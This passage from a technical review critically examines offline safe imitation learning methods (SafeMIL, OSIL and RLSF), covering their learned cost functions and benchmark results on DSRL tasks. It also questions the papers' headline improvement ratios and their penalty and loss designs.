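SafeMIL uses the learned cost to decide which recordings its policy should copy. The policy learns only from the 200 runs in the mixed set, because the 50 risky runs serve only to train the cost. In each training round, SafeMIL updates the cost network on a pair of bags, then updates the policy network using the current cost.

### Three ways to use the cost

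Burnwal and colleagues describe three versions of the policy step. The simplest sets a threshold $\hat b$, keeps the mixed runs whose total learned cost $C(\tau)$ is at most $\hat b$, and clones those. The version behind their main results keeps every run but weights it by its cost:

$$\min_\pi \sum_{\tau} w(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} -\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t), \qquad w(\tau)=e^{-C(\tau)/\beta}.$$

$\beta$ controls how strict the weighting is, and the experiments use 0.5. A run with a learned cost of 1 then has weight $e^{-2}\approx 0.135$ and a run with a learned cost of 2 has weight $e^{-4}\approx 0.018$, so the first counts about 7.4 times as much in training the policy. With $\beta=5$ the weights would be 0.82 and 0.67, and the policy would be close to a plain clone.

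Only the difference between the costs matters, so costs of 11 and 12 also give a ratio of 7.4. Over a run of 1,000 steps, the discounted total can reach almost 100, and a difference of 10 would give one run 485 million times the weight of the other. The policy would then copy only the few runs with the lowest learned cost. The discount is also a problem here, because late steps count for so little. A run with a learned cost of 1 at each of its last 500 steps would keep 27% of the weight of a harmless run, while one with a cost of 1 at only its first five steps would keep 0.006%. Both problems shrink if the weights apply to the five- or ten-step segments used to train the cost. The published algorithm samples segments for the cost but cites the whole-run formula for the policy, so either reading is possible.

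The last version weights each step by $1-\hat c_\theta(s,a)$. Suppose the recorded drivers stopped at a red light 90 times and ran it 10 times, and the learned cost is 0.1 for stopping and 0.9 for running the light. The weighted counts are $90\times 0.9=81$ and $10\times 0.1=1$, so the policy runs the light on 1.2% of approaches instead of 10%. This version can learn from the harmless parts of a risky run, which run weighting mostly discards. But a step's weight doesn't account for what happens afterwards. If a junction is so dangerous that every action there has a learned cost of 0.9, the weights cancel and the policy behaves like a plain clone there. The policy also doesn't learn to avoid the turn that leads to the junction, unless that turn has a high cost of its own. Weighting a whole run does discourage the turn, because the run's weight reflects everything that happened after it.

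### No limit on the policy's own cost

None of these versions enforces the CMDP constraint, which limits the policy's own expected cost. The threshold $\hat b$ applies to the recorded runs, and a policy can incur more cost than the runs it copies. Small errors can lead the policy to states that the recordings don't cover, where it has no recorded actions to imitate.

$\beta$ is no substitute for a cost limit either. A designer who wants at most 25 unsafe steps per run can't work out $\beta$ from that number. They would have to train several policies and compare their true costs, but true costs can't be measured in this setting. OSIL does penalise the policy's own expected learned cost.

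Imitation can still work well if the selection is good, and the benchmark that supplied SafeMIL's data includes a test of this. The benchmark, DSRL (*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*), has more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks. Its creators trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms on each task while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, merged the recordings and thinned out runs with nearly the same reward and cost. They then tested offline methods on the data, with cost limits of 20, 40 and 80 for the tasks that SafeMIL uses. The table gives cost divided by the limit, averaged over the three limits, so a value above 1 means that cost exceeded the limit on average.

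| Task | Cloning all runs | Cloning truly safe runs | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d-Velocity | 3.88 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Swimmer-Velocity | 4.72 | 1.07 | 7.58 |
| Ant-Velocity | 3.72 | 0.29 | 3.28 |
| Point-Circle2 | 4.17 | 0.99 | 8.61 |
| Point-Goal1 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.66 |
| Point-Button1 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 1.35 |

The middle column comes from a policy that clones only the runs whose true cost was within the limit. The threshold version of SafeMIL would produce the same policy if its learned cost sorted the runs perfectly. Even without a constraint, this policy stayed within the limit on five tasks and only slightly exceeded it on Swimmer. So on these tasks, selecting the right runs with the learned cost may matter more than constraining the policy.

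### The other methods and the reference

The three navigation tasks use a simple robot called Point. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) documents all three. In Circle, the robot earns reward for fast laps close to a circle but incurs a cost outside a boundary that cuts across it, so the best route that avoids the cost follows the boundary for part of the way. In Goal, the robot drives to a series of target positions among hazards. In Button, it presses a series of highlighted buttons while obstacles move around it.

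Burnwal and colleagues compare SafeMIL with four methods that use the same recordings. Plain cloning imitates the whole mixed set. DWBC-NU trains a network $d(s,a)$ to distinguish steps in risky runs from steps in the mixed set, then weights each cloned step by $1-d(s,a)$. Its loss corrects for the risky steps hidden in the mixed set, using an assumed share of 0.5. T-REX-WBC applies T-REX to pairs of five-step segments, ranking the segment from the mixed set above the one from a risky run, and weights each cloned step by the learned reward. This makes it close to SafeMIL with a bag size of 1 and step weighting. SafeDICE estimates how often a safe policy would take each step and weights the cloning accordingly.

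They trained every method for a million updates with five random seeds and tested the resulting policies on 50 runs. For reference, they also trained COptiDICE, an offline constrained reinforcement learning method, on the mixed set with the true rewards and costs restored. They report cost as the policy's average cost per run minus COptiDICE's, so 0 means the two are equal. They scale reward so that a random policy scores 0 and COptiDICE scores 1. They count a policy as successful if its cost is close to or below 0 and its reward is close to or above 1.

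This reference is a poor standard of safety. In the DSRL tests above, COptiDICE exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, and its cost on Point-Circle2 was more than eight times the limit. Its results may differ on SafeMIL's data, which is a different selection of runs, but a cost of 0 in the next table doesn't imply that a policy meets any particular limit.

### Results

The table gives mean costs relative to COptiDICE, with 95% confidence intervals. Lower is better.

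| Task | Plain cloning | DWBC-NU | T-REX-WBC | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d-Velocity | 14.72 ± 4.35 | 18.91 ± 9.94 | 9.28 ± 6.57 | 6.91 ± 4.85 | 1.19 ± 1.43 |
| Swimmer-Velocity | 89.79 ± 27.12 | 118.39 ± 31.64 | 60.43 ± 8.95 | 142.58 ± 38.67 | 10.16 ± 3.05 |
| Ant-Velocity | 38.51 ± 6.29 | 44.61 ± 5.99 | 25.68 ± 9.53 | 40.96 ± 8.35 | 0.86 ± 0.71 |
| Point-Circle2 | 83.38 ± 8.84 | 84.69 ± 7.83 | 4.83 ± 1.24 | 65.36 ± 7.72 | 39.18 ± 6.42 |
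| Point-Goal1 | 10.33 ± 1.76 | 15.08 ± 2.55 | 10.97 ± 3.64 | 11.08 ± 1.96 | 5.61 ± 1.75 |
| Point-Button1 | −10.69 ± 10.81 | −15.41 ± 6.41 | −15.14 ± 1.52 | −11.07 ± 5.01 | −10.26 ± 2.50 |

SafeMIL has the lowest mean cost on four tasks. Its advantage is clearest on Swimmer and Ant, where its cost is about 50 and 25 lower than that of T-REX-WBC, the next best method. It gives up little reward to achieve this. Compared with plain cloning, it earns the same reward on Swimmer (0.87), slightly more on Walker2d and slightly less on Ant (0.95 versus 1.00). On Point-Goal1, its cost is nearly 5 lower than that of plain cloning, and its reward is 1.46 versus 1.70.

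On Point-Circle2, T-REX-WBC had a far lower cost than SafeMIL (4.83 against 39.18) and a slightly lower reward (0.88 against 0.94). SafeMIL still removed more than half of the plain clone's excess cost. On Point-Button1, SafeMIL brought no measurable improvement. Its mean cost was the highest of the five methods, slightly above plain cloning's, and its interval lies entirely above that of T-REX-WBC. Burnwal and colleagues call SafeMIL competitive on both tasks, which overstates its performance.

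Every method has a negative cost on Point-Button1, including plain cloning, which makes no attempt to avoid the risky runs. Plain cloning also has a reward of 1.02, so it meets the stated criterion for success. Meeting the criterion on this task is therefore not evidence that the learned cost works.

Burnwal and colleagues also report the mean cost of the worst fifth of runs, again relative to COptiDICE. For Ant, this was 5 with SafeMIL and 99 with T-REX-WBC. On Point-Button1, it was 97 with SafeMIL, the highest of any method. SafeMIL's average cost there was 10 below the reference, so a limit on average cost would miss those runs.

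### "3.7 times better"

The paper's headline claim is that SafeMIL's median performance is 3.7 times better than that of the best baseline. To get this figure, Burnwal and colleagues divided the cost of the best competing method on each task by SafeMIL's cost. They report ratios of 5.54 for Walker2d, 5.97 for Swimmer, 29.88 for Ant, 1.86 for Point-Goal1, 0.12 for Point-Circle2 and 0.51 for Point-Button1. The median is the average of the middle two ratios, $(1.86+5.54)/2=3.70$, so it falls between a modest gain on Point-Goal1 and a large one on Walker2d and matches no task's result. In SafeMIL's favour, each ratio compares it with the best competing method on that task, and four different methods were best on at least one task.

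A bigger problem is that the ratios compare costs after subtracting COptiDICE's mean cost. Subtraction leaves the difference between two methods unchanged but can change their ratio almost without limit. On Ant the costs are 0.86 and 25.68. If COptiDICE's mean cost had been half a unit lower, they would be 1.36 and 26.18, and the ratio would fall from 30 to 19, although neither policy would have changed. If COptiDICE's mean cost was 20, the two policies cost 20.86 and 45.68 per run, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio is also sensitive to uncertainty in SafeMIL's cost. The interval for that cost on Ant runs from 0.15 to 1.57, which corresponds to ratios from about 170 down to 16. On Walker2d the interval includes zero, so the ratio has no upper bound.

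The ratio is meaningless on Point-Button1 because both means are negative. DWBC-NU has the best mean, −15.41, and SafeMIL's is −10.26. Dividing them as for the other tasks gives 1.50, which would make SafeMIL one and a half times better on a task where it incurred about 5 more units of cost. The reported ratio of 0.51 has the right direction, but dividing the published means in either order doesn't give that value. The published means also give 5.81 for Walker2d instead of the reported 5.54, while the other four ratios match apart from rounding. The median of the ratios calculated from the published means would be 3.8 with either 0.51 or 1.50 for Point-Button1, since both values fall below the middle pair. The errors therefore don't change the headline number, but the differences in the table are a much better guide to what SafeMIL achieved.

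### Bag size, segment length and weighting

Burnwal and colleagues varied three settings, each on Swimmer-Velocity and Point-Goal1. One was bag size, which ranged from 1 to 128. On Swimmer-Velocity, the cost fell as the bags grew and then levelled off, as they had expected from Theorem 1. On Point-Goal1, the effect was weak and irregular. They describe larger bags as marginally safer there, but they also describe bags of size 1 and 8 as marginally safer.

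The theorem predicts a different result for Point-Goal1. If half of the mixed runs are safe, the theorem's probability rises from 50% with a bag size of 1 to 99.6% with a bag size of 8, so nearly all of the improvement should come between those two sizes. The weak effect of bag size makes more sense if training only needs the risky segments to be costlier on average, which is as true for single segments as for large bags.

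Even the result on Swimmer may simply be due to larger bags providing more data per update. SafeMIL's batch size is 32, which presumably means 32 pairs of bags per update. Each update would then use 32 risky segments with one segment per bag, and 4,096 with 128 per bag. If the batch size stayed the same throughout the test, the largest bags provided 128 times as much data per update as the smallest, and the number of updates was fixed at a million. The same applies to the comparison with T-REX-WBC, whose batch size is 128 single segments. A run with small bags and a proportionally larger batch would show whether the bags themselves help.

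Segment length hardly mattered. With 128 segments per bag, lengths of 1, 5 and 10 produced about equally safe policies on Swimmer, and longer segments produced slightly safer ones on Point-Goal1. A segment of length 1 is a single step, so its success on Swimmer fits the large-bag analysis, in which the best cost depends only on how often each step occurs in risky and safe runs. It also means that the learned cost for Swimmer doesn't need the order of events, only single steps that show whether they came from a risky run.

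Run weighting and step weighting also performed similarly, with step weighting slightly better on Swimmer and run weighting slightly better on Point-Goal1. This is unsurprising if "run" weights in practice covered segments of five or ten steps, because the two schemes would then differ only in whether a step's weight also reflects its close neighbours.

None of these tests used Point-Circle2, where they would have been most informative. On that task, T-REX-WBC's cost was 34 units lower than SafeMIL's, and the two methods differ mainly in bag size, segment length and weighting. At least one of SafeMIL's choices for these settings, or some combination of them, probably raises its cost there. The large bag, with its all-or-nothing costs, is one possible reason, but this is a guess that can't be confirmed or ruled out from the published tests.

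### Does speed make the velocity tasks easier?

SafeMIL beat every other method on the velocity tasks but on only one of the three navigation tasks. This may be partly because reward and cost both depend on speed in the velocity tasks. For robots such as Walker2d and Ant, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) gives the reward at each step as a weighted sum of a bonus for staying upright and the forward speed, minus a penalty for effort. The cost is 1 whenever the speed exceeds the limit. According to *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025), the limit is half the top speed of a robot trained with ordinary PPO, so a robot trained only to maximize reward will exceed it by a wide margin. Since the state includes the robot's velocity, the violation can be detected from a single step.

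A network that learns to classify fast movement as risky will be mostly right on these tasks. Elsewhere the same rule could be wrong, because moving fast toward a target is dangerous only if a hazard is in the way. If this matters, SafeMIL should help most where the risky runs earned much more reward than the safe ones. The dataset's mean returns allow a rough check. In the table, "cost saved" is plain cloning's mean cost minus the method's, so COptiDICE's cost cancels out.

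| Task | Extra reward of risky runs | Cost saved by SafeMIL | Cost saved by T-REX-WBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer-Velocity | 63% | 79.6 | 29.4 |
| Ant-Velocity | 54% | 37.7 | 12.8 |
| Point-Circle2 | 28% | 44.2 | 78.6 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 18% | 13.5 | 5.4 |
| Point-Button1 | 9% | −0.4 | 4.5 |
| Point-Goal1 | 1% | 4.7 | −0.6 |

Both methods saved most on the three tasks with the largest gap in reward and least on the two with the smallest. Point-Circle2 resembles the velocity tasks in this respect, which makes sense because it also rewards speed and the fastest laps cross the boundary. The savings may therefore depend on how much reward an agent gains by breaking the rule, rather than on whether the task involves velocity or navigation.

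With six tasks this is only suggestive. Another possible explanation is that a method can only reduce cost that the plain clone incurs, and on Point-Goal1 the risky runs had far fewer unsafe steps to begin with. The gap in reward can't explain SafeMIL's lead over its competitors, because they trained on the same runs, and one of them, DWBC-NU, did worse than plain cloning on all three velocity tasks.

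*OSIL* provides better evidence with an experiment that replaced the learned cost with the true one and left the rest of the method unchanged. On the velocity tasks, the results were nearly identical. On Point-Circle2, the true cost gave better results. On Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1, the policies trained with the learned cost were safe but earned less reward than those trained with the true cost. OSIL trains its cost somewhat differently from SafeMIL, so the finding may not fully apply to SafeMIL, but it suggests that trajectory labels are enough to recover a speed limit and less reliable for finding hazards on a map. Real dangers are often more like the hazards than the speed limit. For example, whether it is safe to overtake depends on the oncoming traffic, and driving recklessly may not shorten the trip.

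## OSIL: using the learned cost as a penalty on the policy

SafeMIL uses its learned cost only to choose which recordings the policy copies. OSIL, which the same researchers presented in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, also uses the learned cost to penalize the policy's own actions. During training, it predicts how much learned cost those actions will lead to and adds a penalty for it to the behaviour cloning loss. Unlike SafeMIL, OSIL does not use bags, and it allows trajectories of every cost level in the mixed set.

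For each of the six DSRL tasks, Burnwal and colleagues put every run with a reward in the upper half into the mixed set, whatever its cost. On Point-Circle2 that gave 673 runs. They then drew 50 risky runs at random from those that were also in the top 30% by cost, and deleted all costs and rewards. The mean true costs per run were:

| Task | Risky runs | Mixed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d-Velocity | 616.0 | 125.3 |
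| Swimmer-Velocity | 155.4 | 110.4 |
| Ant-Velocity | 460.0 | 122.1 |
| Point-Circle2 | 248.0 | 130.2 |
| Point-Goal1 | 84.3 | 39.3 |
| Point-Button1 | 169.4 | 85.0 |

The risky and mixed collections overlap far more than SafeMIL's safe and risky groups did. On Swimmer, the safety cost of a risky run is only about 40% higher than that of an average mixed run.

### The cost model

An encoder network turns each step into a unit vector $z$, and a linear model turns $z$ into a cost between 0 and 1. OSIL trains both models together with two losses, on segments of five consecutive steps.

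The first is a contrastive loss, which rewards the encoder for placing the steps of one segment close together. For two steps $t$ and $t'$ from the same segment, it adds a term proportional to

$$-\log \frac{e^{z_t\cdot z_{t'}/\eta}}{\sum_k e^{z_t\cdot z_k/\eta}},$$

where $k$ runs over all the steps in the batch and $\eta=0.1$. The product $z_t\cdot z_{t'}$ is 1 for identical vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Because $\eta$ is small, a step with a similarity of 0.9 counts $e^4\approx 55$ times as much in the sum as one with 0.5. The loss falls as neighbours move together and steps from other segments move away, even if all of them show the same ordinary cruising. It makes no use of the safety labels.

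This should help with safety because it addresses a weakness of ranking losses. Haroon and Fleming (2026) point out in *Certified Safety Curation* that a loss that compares segment totals stays the same when individual values change but the totals don't. If a swerve always follows hard braking within the same segments, costs of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two actions fit the data as well as 0.5 and 0.5. The contrastive loss favours the even split, because steps with similar vectors get similar costs. This is a sensible default when danger builds up over several steps, but not when a single action causes the harm.

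The second loss is a pairwise ranking loss. It applies the Bradley-Terry model to a segment from a risky trajectory and one from a mixed trajectory, always labelling the first as having the higher cost. This is SafeMIL's loss with a single segment in each bag.

The label is sometimes wrong because the mixed set includes runs as dangerous as the risky ones. If 30% of the mixed runs are in the same cost range as the risky runs, the mixed run will have the higher cost in about 15% of pairs. Cutting the runs into segments also adds many pairs that can't be ranked because neither segment contains an unsafe step. On Point-Goal1, this would be true of 53% of pairs if unsafe steps fell at random.

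Burnwal and colleagues expect the ranking to work anyway because, as in SafeMIL, mixed trajectories have a lower cost on average. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre appears in 10% of risky segments and 4% of mixed ones. Training then raises its cost about two and a half times as often as it lowers it. For a harmless manoeuvre that is equally common in both, the increases and decreases balance. The learned cost still reflects association with risky runs, so it has all the problems of SafeMIL's cost.

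The OSIL paper criticises earlier preference-based methods for assuming that the mixed set is safe. But PPL, the preference-based method in its tests, trains on the same ranking of mixed over risky segments as OSIL does. OSIL adds the contrastive loss and a different way of training the policy.

### Predicting the cost ahead

OSIL trains a critic, a network $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the total discounted learned cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. It learns by temporal differences, which means that it adjusts each prediction towards the cost of the present step plus its own prediction for the next one:

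$$\text{target} = \hat c(s,a) + \gamma\, Q'(s', \pi(s')).$$

Here $s'$ is the next recorded state and $Q'$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target from shifting too fast. Suppose the turn into a dangerous junction has a learned cost of 0.05, but the critic predicts a cost of 3 from the junction onward. The target for the turn is then $0.05+0.99\times 3=3.02$. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the turn, which it could not learn from SafeMIL's step weighting.

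The target depends on what the policy would do in $s'$, and the recordings may contain no such action. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) explains that a critic that predicts reward is inaccurate for actions missing from the data, and that the policy drifts towards those whose reward is overestimated. With a cost critic, the policy would drift towards actions whose danger is underestimated, such as a swerve that no recorded driver tried. The paper's algorithm, TD3+BC, adds a cloning term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. OSIL uses the same design but replaces the reward critic with the cost critic.

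### Replacing reward with imitation

The cloning term has a second job in OSIL, which is to stand in for the missing reward. Let $\pi_U$ be the policy that produced the mixed set. Burnwal and colleagues prove that the expected total reward of a new policy $\pi$ falls short of $\pi_U$'s by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon\,\sqrt{D_{\max}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

$D_{\max}$ is the largest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. $\epsilon$ is the largest difference, in any state, between the expected future reward of one action and the average over the new policy's actions.

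The proof starts from the known identity that the gap in total reward between the two policies equals a discounted sum, along $\pi_U$'s trajectories, of how much better each recorded action is than the new policy's average choice. If the two policies disagree with probability at most $\delta$ in every state, each term is at most $2\delta\epsilon$ on average. Summing over the steps gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. Pinsker's inequality shows that $\delta$ is at most $\sqrt{D_{\max}}$.

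A policy close to $\pi_U$ must therefore earn nearly as much reward, and the mixed runs all earned a high reward. The maximum divergence over all states is impractical to compute, so OSIL minimises the average divergence over the mixed set instead. Only the $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ term in that average depends on the new policy, so minimising the average is ordinary behaviour cloning.

The bound is weak for a policy that has become safer than the recorded drivers. If the drivers ran a red light on 10% of approaches and the new policy does so on 1%, the divergence at the light is about 0.145. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound then allows a loss of $76\epsilon$. If the new policy never runs the light, the divergence is infinite and the bound places no limit on the loss. The theorem supports cloning good recordings, but it can't guarantee the reward of a policy that has dropped some of the recorded behaviour.

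Averaging weakens it further. Burnwal and colleagues reply that a large divergence can remain only in states that are rare in the recordings, which the agent is unlikely to meet. This is reasonable for a policy that behaves like the recorded drivers, but the penalty is meant to change the policy's behaviour, so the agent may meet those states more often. The rare states can also include emergencies.

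### A penalty with no limit

At this stage the problem still has a cost limit: minimise the cloning loss while keeping the expected value of $Q$ at or below $b$. The loss that OSIL actually minimises is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_U}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big],$$

where $D_U$ is the mixed set and $\alpha$ is the penalty coefficient. The limit $b$ has disappeared. Leaving it out of the policy's update is harmless in itself, because $\alpha b$ doesn't depend on the policy. In the Lagrangian method, though, $b$ returns in the update of the multiplier, which keeps rising until the cost is within the limit. OSIL has no such update, and $b$ is not among the algorithm's inputs. It sets the coefficient by comparing the policy with the recordings:

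$$\alpha = \frac{\bar\alpha}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \exp\big(Q(s_i,a_i)-Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big)}.$$

The base value $\bar\alpha$ is 0.01 for the velocity tasks and 0.005 for the navigation tasks. If the policy's action has the same predicted cost as the recorded action in every state, $\alpha=\bar\alpha$. If its predicted cost is one unit higher in every state, the denominator is $e^{-1}$ and the penalty is about 2.7 times the base value; if it is one unit lower, the penalty is about 0.37 times the base value.

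The penalty therefore depends on how the policy compares with the recorded behavior. On Point-Circle2, the mixed runs had an average true cost of 130. If the critic's cost estimate for a policy is equally high, the policy receives only the base penalty, even if the designer would accept a cost of no more than 25.

Because the formula averages exponentials, the penalty coefficient can also fall when the policy's actions have a higher cost on average. Suppose the cost of the policy's action is one unit higher than that of the recorded action in 99 of 100 states and five units lower in the last. The policy's cost is then 0.94 higher on average, but the last state contributes most of the sum, and the coefficient falls to 0.54 of its base value. Burnwal and colleagues describe the coefficient as rising when the policy's actions are costlier on average, which is true only if the differences don't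 vary much between states.

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of predicted cost relative to imitation, but its value doesn't show how much cost the resulting policy will incur. In the red-light example, suppose the critic predicts 10 more units of cost for running the light than for stopping. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the loss is lowest when the policy runs the light on 9.2% of approaches, down from 10%. Reaching 1% would take a coefficient of about 0.9. These figures don't carry over to the six tasks, where actions are continuous and the cloning loss has a different scale, but the level of cost can't be read from the coefficient there either.

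*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues in general against using such coefficients for firm requirements. In one of its examples, half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable coefficient took seven training runs. It also constructs a problem in which every coefficient either breaks the constraint or overshoots it at a large loss in performance. The objection applies to OSIL because its coefficient, although it varies during training, does not respond to a required level. *Position* exempts classical penalty methods, which *CSPO* (2026) sets out for CMDPs. These methods penalise only the excess over a stated limit, whereas OSIL penalises all predicted cost.

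Restoring $b$ would not be enough, because the limit would apply to the learned cost, which can be too low. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that Bradley-Terry models can rank trajectories correctly and still underestimate their average cost. True costs often have a long upper tail, since one collision tends to lead to others, whereas learned costs tend to be distributed symmetrically. If four runs have true costs of 5, 10, 15 and 170 and learned costs of 5, 10, 15 and 20, the learned costs rank the runs correctly. But the true average is 50 and the learned average is 12.5, so a policy that produced these runs would meet a limit of 25 on the learned cost while its true cost was twice that limit.

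The penalty formula is also ambiguous about $s_0$, the state at which it evaluates the critic. In the paper's notation, $s_0$ is the first state of a run. If the code also uses that state, and holds the critic fixed while it updates the policy, as such algorithms usually do, the penalty directly corrects only the first action of each run. If $s_0$ instead means the start of a sampled segment, which can lie anywhere in a run, OSIL would do much the same as TD3+BC, which averages over all recorded states.

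### Results on the six tasks

Burnwal and colleagues compared OSIL with plain cloning, SafeDICE, PPL and DWBC (a version of the discriminator method from the SafeMIL tests). They trained each method for a million updates with five random seeds. For reference, they used the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), an offline method that had access to the true rewards and costs. On their cost scale, 0 is CDT's cost and 1 is the maximum cost of a run.

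OSIL reached a cost comparable to CDT's on both groups of tasks while keeping a high reward, though most of the other methods also did this on Walker2d. SafeDICE performed about as well as plain cloning on most tasks. Burnwal and colleagues suggest that this is because SafeDICE assumes the mixed set contains only low-cost and high-cost runs, which isn't true of their data. PPL did better than SafeDICE and plain cloning but worse than OSIL. Since PPL learns from the same ranking as OSIL, this gap is some evidence that OSIL's contrastive loss, critic or penalty improves the results.

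OSIL's headline result is a nearly 2.8-fold improvement over the best competing method, on results averaged over the six tasks. If this is a ratio of costs on the scale above, it changes with the cost of the reference method, which is also a defect of SafeMIL's 3.7.

CDT is also a doubtful standard of safety on two of the tasks, Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1. When Haroon and Fleming trained it on the standard DSRL data, it exceeded a cost limit of 25 on both, and on the six other Goal and Button tasks they tried. Lowering its target cost to a fifth of the limit did not fix this.

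The OSIL paper and its appendices neither cite SafeMIL nor compare OSIL with it. We can't tell from the published scores which method is better, because the mixed sets, reference methods and cost scales all differ. The results on Point-Circle2 don't establish that OSIL beats SafeMIL on that task either. OSIL beat PPL there, and T-REX-WBC, which is nearly the same method as PPL, beat SafeMIL, but the two comparisons used different data.

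Removing the contrastive loss raised the cost on every task except Swimmer and left the reward about the same. Most of the other tests used only Point-Circle2. OSIL's performance declined gradually as the number of risky trajectories fell from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, but it beat the other methods at every size. It also declined as the mixed set shrank from 673 trajectories to 100. Shorter segments worked better among the lengths tested, from 2 to 30 steps, perhaps because the contrastive loss makes all the steps of a segment look alike, and a long segment is more likely to contain both safe and unsafe steps.

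Results also depended heavily on $\bar\alpha$, which Burnwal and colleagues varied from 0.0001 to 0.1. The adaptive coefficient consistently gave safer policies than a fixed one. A designer would still have to choose $\bar\alpha$, and the paper offers no way to do so without measuring true costs.

### Checks against true costs and wrong labels

In an appendix, Burnwal and colleagues compare the predicted total cost of each mixed run with its true total. The totals agreed well on Walker2d, Ant and Point-Circle2, but only partly on Swimmer, Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1. In the main text, they describe this as recovering the true cost function in most environments, which is generous given that the totals agreed well on only three of six tasks. Even correct totals don't show that the predicted cost falls on the right steps.

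The agreement between predicted and true totals is also a poor guide to how well the policy will do. Replacing the learned cost with the true cost improved the policy on Point-Circle2, where the predicted totals had been good, but made almost no difference on Swimmer, where they had been only partly right. Haroon and Fleming, using a different method, similarly found that accuracy on unseen comparisons did not predict whether the resulting policy was safe.

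A second appendix tests wrong labels on Point-Circle2. With 20% of the risky set replaced by runs drawn from the mixed set, OSIL still outperformed the other methods. Its results worsened as the share rose to 50%. This kind of error is mild, as a short calculation shows. Let $d_R$ and $d_M$ be the frequencies of a step in risky and mixed runs, as before, and let $\nu$ be the share of wrong labels. The contaminated risky set has frequencies $(1-\nu)d_R+\nu d_M$, and their difference from the mixed set is

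$$(1-\nu)\,(d_R-d_M).$$

With 20% noise, every difference shrinks to 80% of its size but keeps its sign. Systematic errors, such as a reviewer marking every night drive as risky, would change the signs for some steps, but the test doesn't cover them.

OSIL failed when the risky runs also had low rewards. Burnwal and colleagues tested this on Point-Circle2 and Point-Goal1, with mixed sets that covered the full range of rewards and costs, and none of the methods learned a safe policy. They explain that an agent can get a low reward in many ways, such as standing still or circling, so a small set of risky runs includes too few of them. They say they did not design OSIL for this case. The case matters for accident records because a drive that ends in a collision often doesn't reach its destination, and so has a low reward.

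## RLSF: one unsafe step makes a segment unsafe

SafeMIL and OSIL have no run that is certainly safe, because their data are fixed and nobody is available to judge the mixed set. An earlier method, RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), which Chirra and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, avoids this problem by learning online. The agent collects new trajectories as it trains, and between training rounds an evaluator labels some of them. The evaluator can be a person, or a program that needs too much computation to run at every step. The designer supplies the reward and the cost limit, so the cost of each step is the only missing part of the CMDP.

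### The labelling rule and its likelihood

The evaluator watches a whole trajectory, then judges consecutive segments of $k$ steps, where $k$ ranges from 1 to the trajectory's length. A segment is unsafe if at least one step in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues preferred this rule to counting unsafe steps or trusting the evaluator's own judgement because they expected people to apply it more consistently. It is the standard rule in multiple instance learning, with the segment as the bag and the step as the instance, although they do not present RLSF that way.

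Let $p(s,a)$ be the network's estimate of the probability that a step is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so, treating the steps as independent, its probability of being safe is

$$P=\prod_{t=1}^{k} p(s_t,a_t).$$

This is product pooling again, in terms of safety instead of risk. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit such a model, minimises $-\log P$ for each segment labelled safe and $-\log(1-P)$ for each segment labelled unsafe.

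On long segments this goes wrong. If the network considers every step of a 1,000-step run 99% safe, then $P=0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$, and the run as a whole looks almost certainly unsafe. An unsafe label then leaves the network with almost nothing to correct, although it has no idea which step was to blame. In symbols, the derivative of $-\log(1-P)$ with respect to one step's probability $p_t$ is

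$$\frac{P}{p_t\,(1-P)},$$

which is also about 0.00004 here. An untrained network that gives every step a probability of 0.5 is in a worse position, because the product is then about $10^{-301}$ and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. At the other extreme, the derivative grows without limit as $P$ approaches 1. When Chirra and colleagues tried a few training steps with this loss and whole-trajectory labels, the gradients were large and soon either vanished or exploded.

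### Giving every step its segment's label

Their solution is a surrogate loss, which replaces $1-\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$ with $\prod_t \big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)$. In words, it replaces the probability that *at least one* step is unsafe with the probability that *all* of them are. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss for a segment splits into a separate term for each step:

$$-\sum_t \log p(s_t,a_t)\ \text{ if safe}, \qquad -\sum_t \log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)\ \text{ if unsafe}.$$

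This amounts to giving every step the label of its segment, shuffling the steps together and training an ordinary classifier.

The same shortcut did very poorly in the musk experiments of Dietterich and colleagues. Chirra and colleagues expect it to work for safety because the step labels are wrong in only one direction, which is known in MIL theory as one-sided noise. A dangerous step always gets the label "unsafe", while a harmless step gets it only when its segment also contains a dangerous one. With enough data, the network should learn to tell the two apart. An online agent has far more data than the musk researchers had, because it can go through the same kinds of step in thousands of runs.

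Chirra and colleagues prove that the surrogate loss is never smaller than the likelihood loss, so a low surrogate loss guarantees a low likelihood loss. But the surrogate loss can be much higher even when the network is right. If the network correctly gives the steps of the drive (cruising, braking and running a red light) probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 of being safe, the likelihood loss is 0.01, which is nearly perfect. The surrogate loss is 9.2, because it also penalises the high probabilities for cruising and braking.

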